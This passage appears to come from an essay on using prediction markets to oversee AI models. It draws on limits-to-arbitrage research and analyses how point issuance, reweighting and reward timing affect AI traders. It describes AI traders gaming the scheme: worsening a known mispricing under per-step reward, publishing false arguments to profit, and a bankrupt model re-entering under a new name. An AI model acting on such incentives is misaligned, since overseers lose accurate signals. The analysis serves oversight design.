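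All of this concerns the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate a deadline for convergence. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable statement and any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that threshold. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while watching the price. If the statement is provable, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to something below 1, so the price will eventually be below some threshold after that threshold's deadline, which shows that the statement isn't provable. But no program can determine for every statement whether it is provable, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

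The guarantee also doesn't cover any particular day. If somebody replaced a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. Programs far down the list also start with tiny weights. The thousandth has a weight below 2^(−1000), and if its share grew by 0.082 nats per settlement, as in the Kelly example, it would need about 8,400 settlements to become important. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". If an overseer has to decide this month whether to run a program, the guarantee gives no assurance that this month's price is right.

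### Issuing more points

Human traders have limited money, but an overseer can issue points for free, so it could give every AI trader as many as it might need. With b at 100 and 1,000 points to spend, the informed trader in the running example can easily move the price to 0.90.

But everyone else gets the points too. Suppose a second trader has misread a function and believes the right price is 0.10. It pushes the price from 0.90 to 0.10, risking 220 points, and the informed trader pushes it back. If neither changes its mind, they continue until both have spent their 1,000 points, and the price ends at 0.25. If each had started with 50 points, the price would have ended at 0.42. With unlimited points they would never stop, and the price would always match the belief of whoever traded last.

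In a market of Kelly bettors, multiplying every trader's budget of points by ten leaves the price at 0.502, because each trader's share of the wealth is unchanged. The informed trader's stake is still too small relative to the others'.

The overseer could give more points only to the accurate traders, but it needs some way to identify them. It can use settled questions, but then the market relies on selection again, which takes 56 settlements. Giving new points to traders who have lost theirs undoes that selection. If the overseer restores everyone's original share after each settlement, the price stays at 0.502 forever. Letting a bankrupt model return under a new name with a new allowance has a similar effect.

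Issuing points therefore doesn't give the overseer more questions with known answers. If human experts can establish the answer to one question a week, 56 settlements take more than a year, and the developer may well have replaced the models by then. The questions that experts can settle are also likely to be easier. A trader who gets rich on those may be bad at the questions for which the overseer needs a market, some of which may never be settled.

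Computing power stays scarce as well. A trader with a million points still can't check a long program without enough processing time, and if it can exchange points for processing time, giving out more points means committing more processing time. The training signal, meaning the graded outcomes from which a model learns, is also scarce, because multiplying every reward by ten adds no information about who was right.

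Play money can still work as a stake if losing it reduces a model's reward or its influence on later prices. Losing it has these effects only if the overseer keeps it scarce.

### A shortage in the currency market

A price can stay wrong even in a very wealthy market if traders can't commit enough of that wealth to correcting it. The clearest example involves covered interest parity, a rule that links interest rates in two currencies to the exchange rates between them.

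Suppose a Swiss franc costs $1.25 today, and interest rates are 4% a year in dollars and zero in francs. Somebody with a million dollars can lend it and have $1,040,000 in a year. Or they can buy 800,000 francs, agree today on the rate for changing them back into dollars, and hold them for a year. Both options should return the same amount, so the agreed rate, called the forward rate, should be $1.30.

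If it is $1.303 instead, a bank can borrow a million dollars, take the route through francs, and receive $1,042,400. After repaying the loan, it has $2,400 left with almost no risk. But the trade also adds a million dollars to the bank's balance sheet. If the bank must fund $30,000 of that with its shareholders' money, and they expect a 10% return, the trade costs $3,000 and isn't worth doing.

Gaps of this kind still exist. In a July 2026 Swiss National Bank working paper, *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, Borner and Sorg describe the failure of parity as persistent. They attribute it to the general demand for dollars in forward markets combined with limits on dealers' balance sheets. They studied the daily gap between the dollar and the franc for contracts of every length and found that three patterns explain almost all its movements: a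 slow change in the overall level, a temporary difference between short and long contracts, and sharp movements in the shortest contracts around the end of each quarter, when many banks report their balance sheets. One would expect this quarter-end timing if balance-sheet limits are responsible.

As with Palm, the gap may be a fee, here for using a bank's balance sheet, but anyone who inferred interest rates from the forward price would still get them wrong. An oversight market could have the same problem if its operator capped the total stake each model could have in open bets. A model that had reached the cap could not bet on an error it had just found, even if it had plenty of points left.

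### Publishing the evidence

A trader who can't afford to move the price may be able to persuade others to do it. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (Ljungqvist and Qian, 2016) studied 124 campaigns in the United States between 2006 and 2011 in which small investors bet against a company's shares and then published their reasons. Views of the companies' official filings jumped, trading increased and share prices fell. Most of the selling that corrected the price came from existing shareholders, who had read the evidence and could sell without borrowing shares.

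This is good evidence that a trader with a small stake can still get a price corrected. But the campaigns were not a random sample of errors. An investor has little reason to go public without evidence that will convince strangers, so the study can't show how often small traders found an error and had no way to prove it. Publishing also works only when ignorance is what keeps the price wrong. Newspapers covered the Palm mispricing, but that didn't correct it because short sellers still couldn't borrow enough shares.

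AI traders could use the same strategy. Suppose the trader with 50 points buys Yes until the price reaches 0.70 and then publishes its analysis of the code. Other traders check it, agree, and push the price to 0.90, for a combined expected profit of 11.9 points. The first trader can then sell its contracts back to the market maker for 71 points, which lowers the price to 0.80 until the others buy again. It makes a profit of 21 points without waiting for settlement and can use the 71 points on the next error.

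This works only if checking the evidence costs the others less than the 11.9 they can expect to earn from it. Some evidence costs little to check. An input that makes a program reveal its database can cost a lot to find, but anyone can run it, and a computer can quickly verify a formal proof. But an argument with 1,000 steps, any of which might be wrong, may cost each reader as much to check as it cost the author to write. Readers also need enough stake of their own and the ability to recognize the error, which they may lack if they are copies of the model that made it.

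If readers can't check the evidence and have to decide whether to trust it, a liar can also profit by publishing. A trader can buy Yes at 0.50, publish a convincing but false argument, and sell before the question settles, once others have raised the price. It makes the same profit of 21. The operator could prevent this by making anyone who publishes evidence hold their contracts until the question settles. But an honest trader with 50 points would then have nothing left to bet on the next error until settlement.

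## Losing before being proved right

A trader who has to hold a position until settlement also has to cover any losses along the way. In Shleifer and Vishny's example of the two German bond contracts, suppose that soon after the trade the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 marks while London stays at 240,000. The gap has doubled, which makes the trade more attractive, but the Frankfurt exchange now demands 5,000 marks to cover the loss so far. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even if the two prices meet a week later. The fourth premise, that the informed trader survives losses before settlement, is then false.

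### Investors who leave after a loss

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, which has three dates, an asset is worth V and everyone learns this at date 3. Anyone who buys it below V and holds it until then is certain to profit. Before date 3, some buyers are noise traders, whose orders aren't based on evidence about value and who may be too pessimistic. A group of fund managers knows V, but they invest money for people who neither know V nor understand the strategy, so these investors judge the managers by their returns.

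There is one unit of the asset. Noise traders spend V − S on it, where S measures their pessimism. The managers have funds F₁ at date 1 and spend D₁ of them. At date 2, if the asset is still too cheap, they spend everything they have, F₂. Since there is only one unit, its price equals the total amount spent:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

The funds available at date 2 depend on how the managers have done so far:

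F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁)

The managers' loss is D₁(1 − p₂/p₁), and a measures how strongly investors react to it. If a is 1, the funds shrink only by the loss. If a is 1.2, investors withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost.

Suppose V = 1, S₁ = 0.3, F₁ = 0.2 and a = 1.2, and the managers invest everything at date 1. The price is then 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. At date 2 the noise traders become more pessimistic, so S₂ is 0.4. The two remaining equations become p₂ = 0.6 + F₂ and F₂ = 0.2 − 0.24(1 − p₂/0.9), which give a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164. These figures are from Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example.

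The managers held 0.222 units of the asset at date 1 but can afford only 0.214 at date 2, so they sell some at 0.76 even though they know it will be worth 1 at the next date. The table shows the results for other values of a.

| Investors' reaction to losses | Price at date 2 | Managers' funds | Units held |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace whatever was lost | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| They neither add nor withdraw (a = 1) | 0.771 | 0.171 | 0.222 |
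| a = 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| a = 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.167 |
| a = 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |

With constant funds, the managers would buy more as the price fell, and the price would be 0.80. In the worked case, most of the difference comes from the loss itself, and only a little from withdrawals. This changes quickly as reactions get stronger. When a is 2, the managers sell a quarter of their holding, and when it is 3, they have left the market. The price also becomes more sensitive to pessimism. Each extra cent of pessimism lowers the price by one cent with constant funds, but by 1.36 cents when a is 1.2, because the lower price leads to more withdrawals.

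It is reasonable for investors to leave after a loss, because they can't tell whether it was due to chance, noise traders becoming more confused, or a bad manager. The more managers differ in ability, the more sense it makes to leave. All the managers in the model hold the same asset, so they all lose investors at the same time, and nobody who understands the trade has money left to take it over.

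Fear of such losses can make managers hold back cash even if the losses never happen. In the example, managers invest everything at date 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%. If it is 50%, they keep some cash, and the price at date 1 is 0.874 instead of 0.90.

Shleifer and Vishny give several reasons why the effect might be weaker in practice. Investors may be slow to withdraw, a manager with many different trades won't lose on all of them at once, and outsiders with fresh money may step in. They expect these defences to fail mainly in extreme cases, when most specialists have already committed their money and outsiders don't understand the market. They also don't conclude that chasing returns always makes prices worse, because if the price recovers in stages, a partial recovery brings the managers new money, which speeds up the rest.

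### Noise traders as a source of risk

At date 1, the managers can't predict what the noise traders will believe at date 2. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) showed that this uncertainty can keep a price wrong even if no investor withdraws money.

In their model, two assets pay exactly the same fixed dividend r forever. People can always convert the first into one unit of consumption and back, so its price stays at 1. The second exists in a fixed quantity, and its price depends on what people will pay. Each trader buys when young and has to sell when old, to the next generation. Some fraction μ of the traders are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price by a random amount with variance σ². If their mistakes average out to zero, then on a day when they happen to make no mistake at all, the price of the second asset is:

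1 − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

γ measures how much traders dislike risk. Suppose half the traders are noise traders, their mistakes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the dividend is 0.05 and γ is 1. The price is then about 0.91, although the asset pays the same as one that costs 1. Everyone who buys it has to sell it later at a price that depends on the mood of the next generation. That risk, which De Long and colleagues call noise trader risk, is the only reason the asset is cheaper.

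The result depends on the traders' short lives. Someone who can wait until the noise traders' mood returns to normal can buy at a low price and be confident of selling at a higher one, and De Long and colleagues show that prices approach the correct value as traders' horizons lengthen. A language model has a short horizon in this sense if its developer will retire it in six months, its contracts settle in a year, and it has to sell them before it is retired.

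Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that markets select against traders who push prices the wrong way, because they must buy high and sell low. De Long and colleagues found that noise traders who are somewhat too optimistic on average can nevertheless earn a higher average return than well-informed traders, although with much more variation. The noise traders hold more of the risky asset, and its price is low because of the risk they create. If they are far too optimistic, they pay too much and the advantage disappears.

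De Long and colleagues tested whether noise traders would survive if newcomers copied whichever strategy had earned more recently. Noise traders die out if they start below a certain share of the market. If they start above it, they make the price so unpredictable that informed traders hardly bet against them. The noise traders then earn more and keep attracting newcomers until they dominate the market. When newcomers also consider the risk behind those returns, the noise traders' influence necessarily shrinks.

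### Waiting for the others to sell

Traders who together have enough money to correct a price may still leave it wrong because no one wants to go first. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), a share price grows faster than the interest rate, at first for good reasons. At some unknown moment it passes the correct value, but it keeps rising because overconfident buyers support it. Informed traders notice one after another, without knowing whether they are among the first or the last. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, or at a final date if they haven't.

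A trader in a bubble risks missing part of the rise by selling early or being caught in the crash by selling late. Suppose the shares gain 1% a day more than cash and would lose 20% if the bubble burst. Staying in for another day pays as long as the chance of a crash that day is below 5%. Early on, each trader expects that too few others have noticed the overpricing to cause a crash, so he stays in, and the price keeps rising long after everyone knows it is too high. If traders notice at sufficiently different times, they never sell in large enough numbers to burst the bubble, and it lasts until the final date. A news event can end it sooner, even if it contains little information, because it lets traders coordinate on when to sell.

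*Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, an earlier paper by Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), is about traders who pay a cost for as long as they hold a position against the error. They too delay trading when they don't know when the others will act, a problem called synchronization risk. Unlike the managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model, these traders could correct the price if they acted together.

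In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) examined the share holdings of 53 hedge fund managers during the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. The study defined technology stocks as the fifth of companies on the Nasdaq exchange with the highest share prices relative to sales. From June to September 1999, just before prices nearly doubled, the hedge funds raised the proportion of their share portfolios in these stocks from 16% to 29%. When the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, the proportion was 31%, while these stocks made up 21% of the market.

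The managers seem to have timed their trades well. Their stakes in individual technology stocks were largest one quarter before those stocks peaked, and they had sold about 25% of them by the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter, while copying their other holdings gave no clear advantage. The filings list only shares that a fund owns, so a fund could have been betting against the sector in other ways. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this using the funds' monthly returns and found that most types of hedge fund gained when technology stocks did.

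This is better evidence for Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory than for Shleifer and Vishny's. Fear of early losses explains why someone would refuse to bet against the bubble, but not why he would buy into it. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) similarly found that hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers among institutions, and that when prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions of all kinds sold while individuals bought faster. But the hedge funds in Brunnermeier and Nagel's sample owned only about 0.3% of all American shares, so they could not have corrected prices by themselves, and their study covers a single episode.

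Two of the managers show the choice that the rest faced. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management had sold almost all its technology stocks by 1999. Its investors left as the bubble grew, although Tiger lengthened the notice they had to give from three months to six. One of its main funds lost about 25% of its assets to withdrawals in the last quarter of 1999, and Robertson announced its liquidation in March 2000, the month technology prices began to fall. In 1999, Soros Fund Management bet against internet shares too early. It then raised its technology holdings from under 20% to about 60% of its portfolio in one quarter and attracted new money. Its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, sold too late because, he said, he had expected the boom to last a little longer. He resigned in April 2000.

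### Gaps that widened first

Whether prices were wrong in 1999 remains a matter of judgment. Mispricing is easier to identify when a company is worth less than the shares it owns in another company, as 3Com was when it owned Palm. Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002), in *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, collected 82 such cases from 1985 to 2000. In 30% of them, the link between the two companies ended before the gap closed, usually because someone bought one of them. After that, a trader who had bought the parent and shorted the subsidiary had no reason to expect the prices to meet. The rest converged, but the 82 cases lasted from one day to 2,796 days, and the gaps often widened during that time.

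The worst case involved Creative Computers, which sold 20% of its online auction business, Ubid, to the public in December 1998 and promised to give the rest to its own shareholders after at least six months. On 9 December, prices implied that everything else Creative Computers owned was worth minus $28 million. A trader who bet that this mispricing would be corrected, and borrowed as much as the rules allowed, could expect to earn about 45% in six months. By 18 December, the figure had fallen to minus $94 million, and the trader faced a margin call, a demand to provide more money or sell part of the position. Mitchell and colleagues assume that the trader sold. Over the next three trading days, the figure fell to minus $766 million, and the trader faced another margin call each day, losing 84%, 91% and 63% of what was left.

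The gap closed the following June, when Creative Computers distributed the Ubid shares as promised. The trader earned 150% on the money he had left. Although his trade had been right from the start, he lost 99% over the whole period.

Across all the cases, a specialist's returns would have been about 50% higher if the gaps had closed smoothly. A trader could have avoided every margin call by keeping enough spare cash, but would then have earned little more than the interest on a safe investment. Spreading the money over several trades helped more. In December 1998, it would have reduced a trader's margin calls from four to one. Mitchell and colleagues therefore doubt that early losses fully explain why traders stayed away. They think another reason was that, even after 16 years, there had been too few cases to show how profitable the strategy was.

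Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, lost far more in the same year. It bet mainly that small gaps between the prices of closely related bonds would narrow. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own and had borrowed roughly 25 times as much, so a 4% fall in the value of its holdings would wipe it out. In August Russia defaulted on part of its debt, investors rushed into the safest and most easily traded bonds, and the gaps widened. The fund lost 44% of its capital that month. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue in which 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. They wound it down over the next year or so and got their money back. The fund had borrowed so much that it might well have failed in some other crisis, so its collapse doesn't show that all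 its trades were sound, but after its losses it could no longer choose how long to hold them.

Investors and lenders also forced sales on a larger scale. Franzoni's lectures on the limits of arbitrage, in *Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), summarize his work with Ben-David and Moussawi on the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Hedge funds cut their share holdings by 12% in the worst quarters of 2007 and by 31% in those of 2008. Withdrawals and borrowing together account for 78% of these sales. Mutual funds, which borrow little, hardly sold.

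Forced sales move prices. Gromb and Vayanos describe a study by Coval and Stafford of mutual funds that had to sell shares because investors were withdrawing their money. The shares under the most pressure fell 7.9% more than otherwise expected over about six months, then gained back 6.1% in the following year. If the funds had sold only because they knew something bad about the companies, there would have been no reason for the shares to recover.

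### An overseer who reweights by price

Much of this danger disappears when traders pay for their contracts in full. Under Hanson's rule, the trader in the running example spends 160.9 on 219.7 contracts that "the program is safe", and can't lose more than the 160.9. If others then push the price from 0.90 down to 0.30, nobody can demand another payment, and the contracts still pay 219.7 if the program is safe. This corresponds to a = 1 in Shleifer and Vishny's model. The trader keeps its contracts but can't buy more at the lower price. Betting against a claim is equally safe, since a trader who buys No contracts can lose only what it paid, unlike a short seller, whose losses have no limit.

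If traders could borrow, they could again be forced to sell before being proved right. Suppose the trader bought its contracts with borrowed points, and the lender demands repayment when the price is 0.30. At that price the contracts appear to be worth 65.9 points. But each sale lowers the price for the next one, so selling them all raises only 31.0 points. It also pushes the price down to 0.05, when it should be 0.90.

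An overseer can have a similar effect without lending anything, by reallocating stakes, computing power or training weight according to how prices have moved. In one simple market, the price is the average of two models' beliefs, weighted by their stakes, as with Kelly bettors. The informed model gives the claim a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it 0.50. They start with equal weights, so the price is 0.70. Then the second model reads a misleading report and lowers its probability to 0.30, and the price falls to 0.60.

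The claim will settle in a few months. Rather than wait, the overseer compares the models' latest forecasts with the new price each week and halves the relative weight of the model whose forecast was further off. In the first week, the new price is 0.60. The informed model's forecast of 0.90 is off by 0.30, while the other model's old forecast of 0.50 is off by only 0.10, so the overseer halves the informed model's relative weight.

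| | Informed model's share of the weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 1/2 | 0.70 |
| After the report | 1/2 | 0.60 |
| After the first cut | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| After the second | 1/5 | 0.42 |
| After the third | 1/9 | 0.37 |
| After the fourth | 1/17 | 0.34 |

Neither model learned anything after the report, so the price fell from 0.60 to 0.34 entirely because the overseer changed the weights. Each cut to the informed model's weight lowered the price, which made that model look worse the following week.

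Suppose the claim then turns out to be true. Settlement multiplies the ratio of the informed model's stake to the other's by 0.90/0.30, or 3. Without the cuts, the informed model's share would rise from a half to three quarters. After four cuts, it rises only from 6% to 16%, so the model ends with far less influence than it had at the start, although it was right all along. Splitting its stake among ten identical copies would not have helped the price recover, because the overseer would have cut all ten stakes in the same weeks.

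The overseer has the same excuse as Shleifer and Vishny's investors. If prices usually move towards the truth, a model that predicts the next price well is probably a good judge, and one that is repeatedly far off may be incompetent. If the second model had moved gradually to 0.90, the rule might have helped. The rule fails when the other models share a mistake that lasts longer than the overseer will wait, which is when the overseer particularly needs the model that disagrees.

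Rewarding models for their trading profits before settlement could also favor the models that take the largest risks. Under De Long and colleagues' first rule, newcomers choose strategies by their recent returns, and noise traders can take over if there are enough of them. An overseer who gives more points each month to the models whose positions have gained most would be using much the same rule. Adjusting for risk, as in the second rule, would help if the overseer could measure that risk.

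Synchronization problems carry over in part. A trader can profit from riding an error only by selling to others before settlement, so an operator who makes everyone hold their contracts removes that incentive. Waiting to correct an error can still be more profitable than correcting it immediately. If the informed trader in the running example expects others to push the price from 0.50 to 0.30, it expects to earn 79.4 by waiting and then correcting the larger error, compared with 36.8 by correcting the smaller one now. Waiting is better unless the chance that another informed trader will correct the price first is about even or higher. Competition between informed traders therefore encourages earlier correction, although it reduces what each can earn from a search.

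### Reward at every step

The effect is strongest when a model receives training reward at every step. Suppose the reward for each trade is the change in the market value of the model's contracts by the next step. The informed trader has evidence that the program is very probably safe, but it can also predict that the other traders will have set the price at 0.30 by then.

If the trader corrects the price to 0.90, it pays 160.9 for contracts that are worth 65.9 at the next step, so its reward is −95.0. If it instead buys No and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.30, its reward is 8.2, the most it can get. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader does best by reporting what it believes about whatever settles the bet, which here is the next price. Its knowledge of the code therefore matters only if it helps to predict what the other traders will do. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, informed traders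 become too weak to correct the error, but this trader has a reason to make it worse.

The problem comes from the trader's short horizon as much as from the timing of the reward. If the program turns out to be safe, the contracts rise from 65.9 to 219.7 at settlement, which adds 153.8 to the reward. Combined with the earlier −95.0, this gives 58.8, the same total as if the reward had been calculated only at settlement. A model trained to maximize the total therefore has the same incentive as one rewarded only at settlement. Hubinger's market-making scheme rules this out by design, because it requires models that optimize only for the current step.

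Many training methods fall between these two cases because they discount later rewards slightly. If each step reduces a reward's value by 1%, the early loss of 95.0 counts almost in full, while the expected gain of 131.8 at settlement shrinks with every step before it. If settlement comes more than about 33 steps after the loss, the correct trade has a negative expected value.

Paying only at settlement avoids these distortions, but the overseer then can't act on what it sees in the meantime. Investors have the same difficulty with some hedge funds, which don't let them withdraw for one to three years. This protects a good manager through a bad period but also leaves investors stuck with a bad manager. Shleifer and Vishny think this is why such restrictions are uncommon. They cite figures from 1993, when funds from which investors could never withdraw held $20.1 billion of American shares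 and ordinary mutual funds held $617 billion.

As a compromise, an overseer could count early losses less for models with better records, much as Shleifer and Vishny expect investors to be more patient with established funds than with new ones. The overseer could ignore price moves against a model that has done well on many settled questions, but a new model that is right about its first difficult question would still lose its weight.

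The overseer could also let a model's successor inherit its contracts, so that the stake lasts until settlement. But if the developer has already retired the model that made the trade, the reward arrives too late to train it.

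## Waiting too long for settlement

A trader that has paid for its contracts in full can hold them through any losses, but its money stays in the market until settlement. In the running example, the trader pays 160.9 for contracts on "the program is safe". If settlement takes two years and the trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere, waiting costs it 16.9. The whole trade is still worth making because its expected profit is 36.8. But the last contracts cost almost 0.90 each, pay 0.90 on average, and tie up money for as long as the cheaper ones. The trader does better without them, so it stops buying before the price reaches 0.90. The fifth premise, that waiting is worthwhile, is therefore false for these last contracts.

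### The prices at which nobody trades

Suppose a trader gives a claim probability q, can earn a return r per year elsewhere, and must wait t years for settlement. A payment of 1 after t years is then worth e^(−rt) today. A Yes contract is worth q·e^(−rt) to this trader, which buys only below that price. A No contract costs 1 − p and is worth (1 − q)e^(−rt), so the trader bets against the claim only if the price of Yes is above 1 − (1 − q)e^(−rt). It does nothing if the price p lies in between:

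q·e^(−rt) < p < 1 − (1 − q)e^(−rt)

If q is 0.90, r is 5% and t is two years, any price from about 0.81 to 0.91 can stand uncorrected, even if every trader has the evidence for 0.90. The range is 1 − e^(−rt) wide, here 9.5 percentage points, whatever the trader believes.

The table shows this for a trader that puts the probability at 0.90 when the market price is 0.50, with b set to 100 and a 5% annual return available elsewhere.

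| Wait | Nobody trades between | Price at which the trader stops | Expected profit, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 36.8 |
| Six months | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.88 | 32.2 |
| Two years | 0.81 and 0.91 | 0.81 | 21.3 |
| Five years | 0.70 and 0.92 | 0.70 | 8.3 |
| Ten years | 0.55 and 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Fifteen years | 0.43 and 0.95 | 0.50 (no trade) | 0 |

A delay also reduces the incentive to look for errors. If examining the code costs 25, the search is profitable when settlement takes six months but not when it takes two years.

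The trader could sell its contracts before settlement, but under Hanson's rule the price stays at 0.90 only while somebody holds the 219.7 Yes contracts. Keeping the price there therefore ties up somebody's money until settlement.

### Why high prices end up too low

The no-trade range is lopsided. For a trader that believes the probability is 0.90, it extends 8.6 points below that belief and 1.0 point above. For one that believes it is 0.10, the range runs from 0.09 to 0.19. A market that opens at 0.50 therefore stops too close to 0.50, at 0.81 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

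A long wait for settlement can push down the price of a likely event, because a bet on the event ties up more money than a bet against it. Antweiler calls this the money-at-risk asymmetry in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. At a price of 0.80, a trader who thinks the price should be 0.82 ties up 0.80 for an expected gain of 0.02, a return of 2.5%. A trader who thinks it should be 0.78 ties up only 0.20 for the same expected gain, a return of 10%. If both could earn 5% elsewhere by the settlement date, only the second will trade, and the price will fall.

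In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) add a settlement delay to Manski's model, in which traders disagree, trade without an automated market maker, and bet everything they have. If the wait is two years and the discount rate is 5% a year, nobody whose belief is between 0.889 and 0.995 trades at a price of 0.90. Without the delay, many of them would have bought and few would have sold, so the price has to fall until enough buyers return. Nobody buys above 0.905, even if they are certain of the outcome.

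The delay lowers the price if beliefs are more common just above the price than just below it, as they usually are when they cluster around a high value. If beliefs are spread evenly around the price, the delay removes as much selling as buying and the price doesn't change.

### Prices on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets that lasted about a month or more on Intrade, an early online exchange. Events priced at 0.80 happened 87% of the time, and events priced at 0.20 happened 15% of the time. The bias toward 0.50 was stronger when more than 100 days remained. It was also stronger in political markets, where the figures were 93% and 11%, but Page and Clemen could not explain why.

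Page and Clemen then checked whether anyone could have made money from the bias. A simple rule of buying contracts priced above 0.50 and selling those priced below it earned an average of 9.55% in the later half of the data. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing from this rule. That is a high rate, but they think it may be realistic for people who enjoy betting or are good at it, because those people could use the same money for many quick bets. The bias persisted even though Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000.

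The model doesn't fit the most extreme prices. Under the model, if savings accounts pay 5%, nobody would buy above 0.95 with a year to go, but people did. Page and Clemen suspect that these traders liked gambling or wanted to influence the price. If so, a long wait also changes who sets the price, because people with good uses for their money leave the market to traders with other motives.

Earlier evidence looked more favourable. *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets* found that markets were accurate at both long and short horizons, in absolute terms and compared with other forecasts. The two findings are partly compatible, because a price can be more accurate than other forecasts and still be too close to one half.

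### Separating the discount from doubt

For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay about $0.96 for a "No" contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance that he would. But buying the contract also tied up money, and the four-cent gain was a return of 4.2%, about what a safe investment paid. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025) calculated that pushing the price of Yes from 3% to 1% would have required locking up over $1 million until the end of the year, for a return of about 1%. Traders put about $3.3 million into the market over the year, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), and those who had bet on No won.

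Hardly anyone would read that $0.96 as real doubt, but with most contracts a price of 0.96 could reflect doubt, the cost of waiting, or both. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat the price as the traders' probability multiplied by a discount factor D that depends on the time to settlement. To estimate D, they selected contracts with as little doubt as possible, keeping those in which one side stayed at 0.90 or above for seven daily checks in a row and dropping those that later fell sharply.

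They then compared contracts with the same time left and took the highest or nearly highest prices. These contracts should have roughly the same discount, so the most expensive ones should be those with the least doubt about the outcome. If the highest price with a year to go is 0.96, the discount for that year can't be much more than 4%. Any doubt left in these prices makes the estimated discount too large.

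Finally, Gebele and Matthes divided prices by the estimated D and checked whether the effect of the wait disappeared. Before the correction, near-certain contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days of waiting. With D based on the very highest prices, which gave an average discount of about 3% a year, the correction removed 48% of this growth. With D based on slightly lower prices, which gave an average discount of about 7%, it removed 88%, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction worked at least as well when they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to others.

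The 48% figure is safer because the lower prices are more likely to reflect real doubt that the method counts as discount. The choice of contracts may also exaggerate the pattern, because dropping contracts that later fell sharply favours those that turned out right, and longer waits leave more time for such falls. On a larger set of about 507,000 daily prices, the correction removed 20% of the squared calibration error for waits over 180 days but only 1% for waits under 30 days. It hardly changed overall forecast accuracy, since most of the error in forecasts of distant events comes from not knowing what will happen.

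The wait can continue after everyone knows the answer. Polymarket pays out only after a separate procedure confirms the result, which takes at least two hours. In the meantime, some holders of winning contracts sell them for 99.9% of the payout to get their money sooner. One account made $23,616 from 34,994 purchases of such contracts, with a median profit of four cents and a median wait of about an hour. An overseer with a long queue of verdicts to confirm would impose a similar cost on every trader who was right.

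### Ten language models and a two-year wait

Studies of real markets can't easily isolate the effect of delay, because events two years away differ from events next week in other ways. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) simulated 400 markets instead, each with ten GPT-5.2 traders. Every trader started with $10,000 and a private sample of 200 draws to estimate the event's probability from. The true probability was either 0.05 or 0.95. After ten rounds of trading, the traders invested their remaining cash elsewhere.

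Maresca told half the groups that the event would resolve in four days and the other half that it would resolve in two years. Over two years, a safe investment paid 8% and a risky one paid 20% on average, while over four days both paid almost nothing. Within each half, contracts earned interest at the safe rate in half of the markets and earned no interest in the rest.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
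|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the last price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best offers to buy and sell, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Total trading | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error without interest and 0.12 with interest, a reduction of 83%. Both figures are far below earlier estimates. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to this experiment and predicted a bias of about 6 points. Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 0.20 and 0.80 with more than 100 days to go.

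The comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it should. Maresca measured the average size of the error in either direction, and prices in the four-day markets were already scattered around the truth. If that scatter was roughly bell-shaped, prices would have had to shift by about two points to raise the average error by 0.72. The results also depend on which price is used. When the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell replaced the last trade, the effect of the delay in the final round fell to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of interest was not significant either.

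Maresca suggests that earlier studies may have mistaken ordinary uncertainty about distant events for an effect of the delay. That uncertainty can't fully explain the Intrade results. It should make prices less extreme, but events priced at 0.80 should still happen 80% of the time.

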